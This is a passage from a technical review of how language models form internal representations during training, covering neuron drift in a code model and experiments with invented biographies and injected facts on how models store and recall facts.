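Accuracy rose a great deal between the untrained model and the first checkpoint, so training made the constructs easier to decode. After that, accuracy had almost no room to improve, because at every trained checkpoint the probes for at least 145 of the 164 constructs scored 0.99 or more. Such scores can't show which constructs the model learned first, or whether anything changed over the remaining 99.8% of training. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) reports a similar plateau in OLMo-2 1B, where mean probing accuracy reached about 0.95 by step 4,000 and stayed there for the next 32,000 steps.

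The contrast was easy, though, because a quotation mark or a comment sign before "for" is nearly enough to give the answer. Wilam tried a harder one, "for" as a loop against "for" in a comprehension, and the median accuracy was again 0.999 from the first checkpoint on. Wilam did not try Voita and Titov's method, which measures how much labelled data a probe needs and could have separated checkpoints with the same final accuracy. The margin, the distance of a test prompt from the probe's decision boundary, did keep changing. It rose for 128 constructs until 84 billion tokens and then fell for 149. These changes are hard to interpret because each probe measures distance in its own units.

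Wilam argues that a probe does not identify individual neurons. That is true of the probes on the residual stream, but Wilam also trained probes on the hidden units for 31 constructs, and a linear probe on hidden units gives each one a weight. A researcher could rank the neurons by weight at each checkpoint, as Dalvi and colleagues did for finished networks, and track how the ranking changes during training. The paper compares the profile only with a probe's accuracy and does not use the weights.

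### What removing the carriers does

To find out whether the model uses its carriers, Wilam measured the loss at places where Python's grammar limits the next token, such as after "for x in y", where a colon has to follow. Only 16 of the 169 constructs have such places, and they gave 24 series of measurements. Between 4.19 and 84 billion tokens, the loss fell in 15 series, stayed flat in six and rose in three. Over the remaining 96% of training, it stayed flat in 20, rose in four and fell in none. Under the strictest definition of "flat", it rose in 14.

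By then the model had little left to learn at these positions. Where only one token was possible, its loss was about 0.09 nats, which corresponds to a probability of 0.91. After "for x", where several tokens can follow, its loss was 0.55 to 0.59 nats. Predicting each continuation at its exact frequency in the prompts would give a loss of 0.57. The model's loss on code in general kept falling.

Wilam then set a construct's 7,373 carriers to zero and compared the rise in loss with the average rise from removing random sets of the same size. The difference is the extra loss.

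| Neurons removed | Tested after | Median extra loss, nats | 95% interval | Constructs with extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current carriers | 4.19 billion tokens | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.14 | 12 of 16 |
| Current carriers | 84 billion tokens | 0.25 | 0.03 to 0.66 | 14 of 16 |
| Current carriers | 2.03 trillion tokens | 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.70 | 14 of 16 |
| Carriers from 84 billion tokens | 2.03 trillion tokens | 0.14 | −0.01 to 0.42 | 10 of 14 |

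An extra 0.40 nats of loss means the right token has about two thirds of the probability it would have after a random removal. The effect varied widely. Removing the carriers of "try" raised the loss by 5.95 nats more than removing random neurons did, and the loss was only 0.09 nats before any removal.

These figures are good evidence that the model uses the carriers as a group, since the profile selected them without reference to the model's output. The evidence that the model depends on them more and more until the end of training is weaker. At 4.19 billion tokens, the carriers of two constructs did more damage than any of 320 random sets. This was true of eight constructs at 84 billion tokens and of the same number at the end. The intervals for 0.25 and 0.40 also overlap almost completely. Most of the growth that is firmly established therefore happened in the first 4% of training.

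By the end of training, only 14% of the neurons that were carriers at 84 billion tokens were still carriers. Removing the old set did not hurt the model significantly more than removing random neurons (p = 0.09). But a test with 14 constructs can easily miss a modest effect, and removing four of the old sets hurt the model more than removing any of the random sets. The direct comparison between old and current carriers is stronger evidence. Removing the old ones hurt the model by a median of 0.28 nats less (interval 0.11 to 0.77), so the current carriers do matter more.

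The carriers' importance did not track the strength of the response. In Wilam's unstandardised activations, the response shrank over training for 148 of the 169 constructs, and for the "for" loop it fell by almost half between the first checkpoint and the last. The standardised response rose for most constructs, but only because the usual spread of the neurons' activations had shrunk.

### Comparing checkpoints at a fixed distance

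A researcher can measure how fast a carrier set changes by the share of carriers that remain at a later checkpoint. OpenCoder's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart up to 84 billion tokens. After that, each comes at 1.25 times as many tokens as the one before, so the gaps grow from 5,000 to 91,000 steps. Around 70 billion tokens, 66% of carriers remained at the next checkpoint, compared with 49% between the checkpoints at 1.5 and 1.9 trillion tokens. The lower share late in training may reflect the much longer gap between checkpoints rather than faster change.

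*Representational drift in a code model* therefore compares pairs of checkpoints at similar distances and subtracts the roughly 16% of turnover that comes from the prompts. The table gives medians over the 169 constructs.

| Distance between checkpoints | Part of training | Excess turnover at the start of that part | At its end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 4.19 to 84 billion tokens | 0.54 | 0.19 |
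| 20,000–30,000 steps | after 84 billion tokens | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 50,000–100,000 steps | after 84 billion tokens | 0.53 | 0.35 |

The change slows down at every distance. Yet near the end of training, about 30% of a carrier set was still changing over 20,000 to 30,000 steps beyond what the prompts explain, roughly twice the noise. The 5% cutoff makes little difference, since sets of the top 1% or 2% of neurons changed at nearly the same rate relative to their own maximum.

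Wilam had expected the carriers of most constructs to settle, and had written down nine predictions about when. A construct's set of carriers counted as settled once the share it kept crossed a threshold and stayed above it. Under the rule Wilam had fixed in advance, 12 constructs appeared to settle, all at 1.527 trillion tokens. This was an artefact, because only close checkpoints were available for comparison near the end of training, which made the sets seem to change less. Wilam then required two ways of choosing the later checkpoint to agree, and at least two further checkpoints to confirm the date. Under this corrected rule, none of the 169 constructs settled.

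A rule strict enough to exclude artefacts might also miss real settling. To check, Wilam altered the measured curves so that the carriers settled at a chosen date and reapplied the rule, with 338 trials for each date and type of settling. The rule detected more than 99% of abrupt settlings at dates from 84 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens. It also detected more than 99% of gradual ones up to 500 billion tokens, but none at 1 trillion or 1.5 trillion. It detected no settling in the unaltered curves, which rules out abrupt settling at almost any date and gradual settling in the first quarter of training. Since the change was still slowing at the last checkpoint, some constructs may have been approaching a stable set that the study could not have detected.

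This is compatible with Yao and colleagues' finding that most of the neurons for subject-verb agreement in Pythia persisted. They followed a few dozen neurons chosen for their effect on the verb, while Wilam followed 7,373 neurons chosen for how strongly they respond. Zhou and colleagues, who ranked all the neurons in a layer, also found that the ranking kept changing.

### Neurons that leave and come back

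Wilam counted about 18 million cases of a neuron leaving a construct's carrier set between neighbouring checkpoints. In 57% of them, the neuron later returned to the set. By comparison, 17% of a group of other neurons that were outside the set at the same moment later entered it. Half of the absences lasted 10,000 steps or less.

Random movement across the 5% line could produce returns like these. Wilam responds that in 92.5% of departures, the neuron's entry in the profile fell by more than it differs between two draws of prompts, and that these neurons returned at nearly the same rate as the other departing neurons. But about a third of departing neurons still ranked between the top 5% and the top 10%, so they were closer to the 5% line than a typical neuron outside the set. Comparing departing neurons with other outside neurons of similar rank would show how much of the threefold difference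 comes from this closeness.

Earlier carrier sets did not recur as a whole. For 167 of the 169 constructs, the set at any checkpoint was most similar to the one at a neighbouring checkpoint, never to one from much earlier. This rules out switching back and forth between a few fixed groups of neurons. Wilam describes a lasting pool of neurons that can carry a construct, with a changing sample of that pool making up the set at each checkpoint.

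### Possible causes of the drift

Neuroscientists call it representational drift when the neurons that carry some information change while the animal's behaviour stays the same. Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, analysed recordings made over weeks as mice ran through a virtual maze. On any one day, a linear decoder could read a mouse's position from a few hundred neurons with an average error of 47 centimetres, compared with about 1.5 metres by chance. A decoder fitted on one day did worse on other days, and its error grew with the time between them.

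Wilam trained a new probe at each OpenCoder checkpoint, so an accuracy of 0.999 shows that some linear probe works at each one, but not that the same probe would keep working. Running the probe trained at the 84-billion-token checkpoint on the final model would test this, and would probably reveal much more change than the accuracy figures do.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) gives a theory of drift for a much simpler network, with two layers of weights and no nonlinear function. Suppose an input produces the hidden activations (1, 0), and the output weights are also (1, 0), so the output is 1. If training turns both vectors to (0.8, 0.6), the output is 0.64 + 0.36, which is still 1. After a quarter turn both are (0, 1), and the other neuron produces the whole output. The loss stays the same throughout,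 so nothing pushes the weights back, and the randomness of training on one example at a time keeps the vectors turning in this way. The theory also predicts slower drift for inputs that appear more often in training.

In OpenCoder, more frequent constructs did not have more stable carriers. Over the 19 early checkpoints, the median rank correlation between a construct's frequency and the share of carriers it kept was −0.07, where the theory predicts a positive correlation. Wilam treats this as a refutation, but the test is weaker than that suggests, because the frequencies come from Python files while the model trained on 607 languages, many of which also have a "for" loop. The theory also may not apply to an MLP block, because rotating the activations there would change the output.

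The theory also predicts that drift slows when the learning rate falls. Drift did slow for all 169 constructs in OpenCoder's final phase, when the learning rate fell from 0.0003 to 0.00001. But Huang, Cheng and colleagues also changed the training text at that point, and about 16% of it was new algorithmic and synthetic material. Either change could explain the slowdown.

In the one layer that Wilam measured, the weights moved less than random steps would have moved them. If each step changed a weight by about the learning rate in a random direction, 25,000 steps would move it by 0.0003 × √25,000, or about 0.047. The weights moved 65% of the distance expected from such a calculation early in training, and only 30% late in training. The exact percentages depend on assuming a particular type of optimiser, but the decline does not. Successive steps increasingly cancelled out, as if the weights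 were wandering within a shrinking region.

Wilam also tested Cammarata's idea that a neuron's meaning spreads to related uses. If it does, a neuron that leaves one construct's carrier set should respond more to related constructs at the same time. For constructs that share a token, this happened 0.65 to 0.86 times as often as by chance, after excluding pairs whose prompts contained the shared token in set A but not in set B. That difference in prompts is enough to put the token's neurons into the carrier set, and with those pairs included the rate was 1.4 to 1.8 times chance. The test was indirect, covered three pairs of early checkpoints, and looked at where neurons went after they left a set, not at everything that activates them.

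Wilam favours the explanation that many different groups of neurons can do the same job, and that training noise moves the model from one group to another. This fits the returning neurons and the weaker effect of the old carriers. However, Wilam arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, and the evidence comes from a single author's analysis of one training run of a fairly small model. The earliest checkpoint also comes too late to show how the carriers formed, since 167 of the 169 constructs already had concentrated profiles by then. Wilam proposes training one model twice on the same text, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one, and saving checkpoints early enough to show the carriers forming.

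## Changing the training data to see what a model builds

Training a model twice with only one thing changed, as Wilam proposes, would remove the main weakness of checkpoint studies. A series of checkpoints shows that one development came before another, but it can't show which change mattered, because the weights, the text used for training so far, and often the learning rate all differ between any two checkpoints.

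Researchers can control the training text, one likely cause of what a model builds, by writing it themselves. Real facts are unsuitable for this because, as *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes, it is hard to estimate how often a given fact occurs even with full access to the training data. A model may also have read the question that a researcher uses as a test. If researchers invent a fact, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, the model can only have learned it from the sentences they supplied.

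### Biographies of invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with a unique name, a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a major, an employer and a city of work. Each biography had one sentence per attribute, drawn from about 50 templates for that attribute. They trained models from scratch on the biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They then tested the models on the same kinds of questions about the other half, whose biographies were also in the training data.

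When each person had one biography, with the sentences always in the same order, the model could recite the text. It predicted the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy. Yet after fine-tuning it answered only 9.7% of the test questions. A model more than five times as large, which read every biography 1,350 times, also failed. Changing the biographies made a large difference:

| Biographies of each person | Test questions answered correctly (%) |
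|---|---|
| One, in a fixed order | 9.7 |
| One, with the sentences shuffled once | 4.4 |
| The same sentences in five shuffled orders | 70 |
| Five with different wording, in a fixed order | 41 |
| Five with different wording, shuffled | 96.6 |

The model could recite a biography without linking its contents to the name, perhaps because other details also identified the person. There are 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birthplaces, so the date and place together single out more than 99% of the people. When the model reaches the employer, it has read both and can identify the person from them, whereas a question supplies only the name. Consistent with this, the model did best on birth dates (33%), which always came straight after the name. Shuffling and rewording the biographies leaves the name as the only dependable clue to who the person is.

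### A probe at the name

Allen-Zhu and Li tested this explanation with linear probes on the last layer, allowing small adjustments to the embeddings. They probed each biography at six positions, one just before each attribute. In the model trained on one biography per person, the probe for the employer scored about 2%, close to guessing, until the word just before the employer, where it reached nearly 100%. In the model trained on five shuffled and reworded biographies per person, the probes for all six attributes scored nearly 100% at the first position, before any of the attributes had appeared. A second kind of probe received only the person's name. Across training sets, its accuracy closely tracked the share of questions the model could answer.

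These probes avoid several problems that weaken other probing studies. Allen-Zhu and Li drew employers at random, so they can't be inferred from names, and the information has to come from the model's weights. The first model's low score works as a control, because a probe able to memorise employers by itself would have scored well on both models. That score is also easier to interpret than most low scores, since the same kind of probe succeeded on a model that differed only in its training text.

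The experiment shows that varied text causes both the early storage and the right answers. It is plausible that the early storage makes the right answers possible, but this is an inference, because the researchers did not intervene on the vectors at the name. The entity cells that Yona and colleagues found in a finished model, which respond at the last token of a name, are consistent with this inference.

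Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, did intervene, in a much smaller setting. Their transformers had four layers and vectors of 32 numbers, and learned 100 facts, each a pair of tokens placed in random sequences of ten types. With too few types per fact, some models never recalled the facts in new types of sequence, however long they were trained. More variety slowed learning at first but helped later. The researchers then repeated the training on the less varied data, using parts from a model trained on more variety. Using both its input embeddings and its output word vectors improved recall in new sequences, but using either alone did not. In this setting, at least, the failure comes from how training shapes those two components together.

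### What other text does to a fact

Whether a model can retrieve a fact also depends on training text that doesn't mention that fact. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, to a training set in which everyone else had one. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities only. Its accuracy on questions about everyone else rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although those people's biographies had not changed, and probes could read their attributes more directly from the model's hidden states at their names. Replacing the celebrity biographies with general text gave no such benefit. Training on the celebrity biographies seems to have led the model to learn a way of storing facts that it then applied to everyone.

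Questions can have a similar effect if they come early enough in training. A model pretrained on biographies mixed with questions about half of the people correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the rest, even though it saw only one biography per person. It learned the answers to the questions first and the biographies later.

When a model has little spare capacity, biographies and questions about the same facts can instead compete. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) describes a small model trained on 15,000 invented profiles, a number chosen to strain its capacity. Trained on biographies alone, the model recalled 83.8% of the facts in them. When the same facts also appeared as questions and answers, recall in the biographies fell to 18.8%, although the model answered nearly all the questions. If the model stored each fact once for both formats, adding the questions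 should not have reduced recall in this way. The result supports the suspicion of Elhelo and colleagues that models keep partly separate copies of a fact for different formats.

### Invented facts in a real training run

These experiments trained models only on biographies, whereas a real model's training text mixes each fact with a great deal of other material. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed the pretraining of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They kept the original text and added 120 invented passages, including one about a government of Mars. Forty passages appeared ten times word for word, 100 steps apart. Another forty appeared ten times in different wordings, and the last forty appeared once. They tested the models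 on 15 unfinished sentences per passage, five copied from it, five paraphrased, and five that required combining several of its statements.

Each time a passage appeared, the log-probability of the right endings jumped, then sank until the next appearance. Facts build up because a new gain arrives before the last one has faded. Passages repeated word for word produced larger jumps than reworded ones, but those gains faded faster, and by step 2,000 the two were about level. The larger model gained more from each appearance. Later checkpoints gained no more than earlier ones, even at the same learning rate, so longer pretraining seems to help because facts come up more often, not because the model gets quicker at absorbing them.

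To measure forgetting, Chang and colleagues computed the share of the gain that remained t steps after the peak:

R(t) = (log-probability at t − log-probability before the first appearance) / (log-probability at the peak − log-probability before the first appearance)

If the log-probability rises from −8 to −5 and later falls to −6.5, R is 0.5. R fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of t. For the 7-billion-weight model at 500 billion tokens, each tenfold increase in t lowered R on copied sentences by about 0.25 when the passages had been identical, and 0.21 when they had been reworded.

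If the line for identical passages is extended, it reaches zero at about 100 billion tokens. From this, Chang and colleagues infer a "learnability threshold", meaning that a model never learns a fact that appears less than once in that many tokens. This could explain why models are poor at obscure facts, but the estimate is fragile. The researchers followed the models for 1,500 steps (about 6 billion tokens) after the last injection, so they extended the line some 17 times beyond their data. They also call the decline a power law, but under a true power law R would never reach zero, so there would be no such threshold.

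### Three stages of learning facts

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studies how the ability to recall facts arises, whereas Chang and colleagues began with models that already had it. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer with 44 million weights on biographies of 64,000 invented people. The model read a newly worded biography each time, and they tested it on sentence templates that had not been used for that person in training. They compared its loss on the attributes with the lowest loss possible for a model with no information about individuals. For a university drawn uniformly from 200, that minimum is ln 200, or about 5.3.

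Training had three stages. The model quickly learned which attribute values exist, which lowered its loss to this baseline. The loss then plateaued for a long time before the model started to learn facts about particular people. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people, which suggests that a model needs several examples about the same person before it can learn that attributes belong to names.

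Zucchet and colleagues suspected that attention was slowing the model's learning. Training adjusts the weights using an error signal that travels backwards along the paths that carried information forwards. If the position that predicts an employer hardly attends to the name, little of that signal reaches the computations at the name, where the model would have to store the fact. To test this, they restarted training from the same initial weights but replaced the model's attention patterns with those of a copy that had trained longer. Patterns from later in the plateau made learning faster, and patterns from after it removed the plateau. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model, probably because attention had settled on words such as "works for" instead of the name.

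This is better evidence than a sequence of checkpoints, since the researchers changed the suspected cause and the plateau disappeared, but it doesn't identify the exact circuit. They also saw attention to names rise during the plateau, but call that analysis "purely correlational".

Training more often on some people than on others shortened the plateau but slowed the learning of the rest, so the best schedule began with a subset of people and then moved on to everyone. This may partly explain why the celebrities in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment helped the model with the other people.

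Fine-tuning on new people did most of its damage in the first few hundred steps. The model's recall of facts about the original people collapsed before it had learned much about the new ones, while its attention patterns barely changed. A network with a single hidden layer of 256 neurons and no attention behaved the same way. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that the new facts mainly overwrite associations stored in the MLP blocks.

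### Circuits that form and are then refined

Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, looked for the same kind of sequence in models that had finished pretraining. They continued to train GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium, TinyLlama and Phi-1.5, which have between 124 million and 1.3 billion weights, on biographies of 50,000 people. Most of the people were invented. The rest were real celebrities with made-up attributes, and the models learned the celebrities' biographies more easily.

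At each checkpoint, Ou and colleagues estimated how much every connection between attention heads and MLP blocks contributed to recalling a fact, and kept the strongest as the circuit. In GPT-2 Small they kept 8,000 of 32,491 connections. They measured how concentrated the circuit was by its entropy,

H = −Σ P log P

where P is each connection's share of the total importance. Four equal connections have an entropy of 1.39, and four with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have 0.94.

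Entropy fell quickly at first and then slowly. In GPT-2 Small, the slowdown came at epoch 7 of 25. Ou and colleagues interpret this as training first forming a rough circuit and then refining it. To check this, they applied the circuit layout from one checkpoint to all the others. Layouts from after the slowdown performed 54% better on average than those from before it. Before the slowdown, the choice of layout made no difference.

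During the first stage, heads that copy information from the name appeared in the middle and later layers. The circuit's layout then stayed stable while recall kept improving, and the researchers conclude that the lower layers were adding detail to their representations of the people. This order agrees with Zucchet and colleagues' finding that the route through attention develops first. The evidence about the lower layers is indirect, because the circuit treats each MLP block as one unit and doesn't show changes among its neurons. In TinyLlama and Phi-1.5 the first stage ended at epoch 1, which leaves little of it to observe.

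### Neurons in models with controlled data

Studies that combine controlled training text with analysis of single neurons seem to be rare. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) comes close. It uses both purpose-built models and GPT-2, which was trained on different text. Its experiments ablate neurons tied to the agent of a sentence, the person or thing that acts. In GPT-2 Small this lowered performance by 9.4%, while ablating random neurons had almost no effect. In GPT-2 Medium the drop was only 0.8%, so the role seems to depend less on particular neurons in the larger model.

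The study also separates two questions that a single ablation may not distinguish. To test whether the purpose-built models need certain neurons to learn the role, the researchers removed those neurons and then fine-tuned the models. In GPT-2, they removed neurons without further training to test whether the model needs them to use what it has already learned.

A more direct experiment would look for entity cells in Allen-Zhu and Li's two models, one trained on a single biography per person and the other on several differently worded ones. If varied wording creates neurons that respond to a person's name and carry that person's facts, ablating them should harm recall only in the second model.

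### From small models to full pretraining

Some conclusions from these experiments don't depend on scale. For example, one well-designed case is enough to refute the claim that a model able to recite a fact can also answer questions about it. But quantities such as the number of wordings a fact needs or the length of a plateau depend on the model, the number of people in the training data and the rest of the text.

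Invented facts are also simpler than real ones. A real person's birthplace, university and employer are related, and a model can often guess one from another. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) restricts each training example to one fact in a fixed template to keep the analysis clear, and acknowledges this limitation.

Some evidence from larger models supports the small experiments. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that models learn to compare entities in three phases. Changing the mix of the pretraining data changed which phases appeared and when. The same phases occurred in OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion weights, trained on natural text.

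Developers have also followed the advice to rewrite training text when training large models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a later part of Allen-Zhu and Li's series, cites runs by Nvidia in which models with 8 billion weights each trained on a trillion tokens. Those trained on a collection that includes rewritten web pages averaged 60.1 on ten tests, compared with 57.0 and 53.2 for two other collections. The collections differ in more than rewriting, so the gap is weaker evidence that rewriting helps than the biography experiments, which changed only the wording and order of the sentences.
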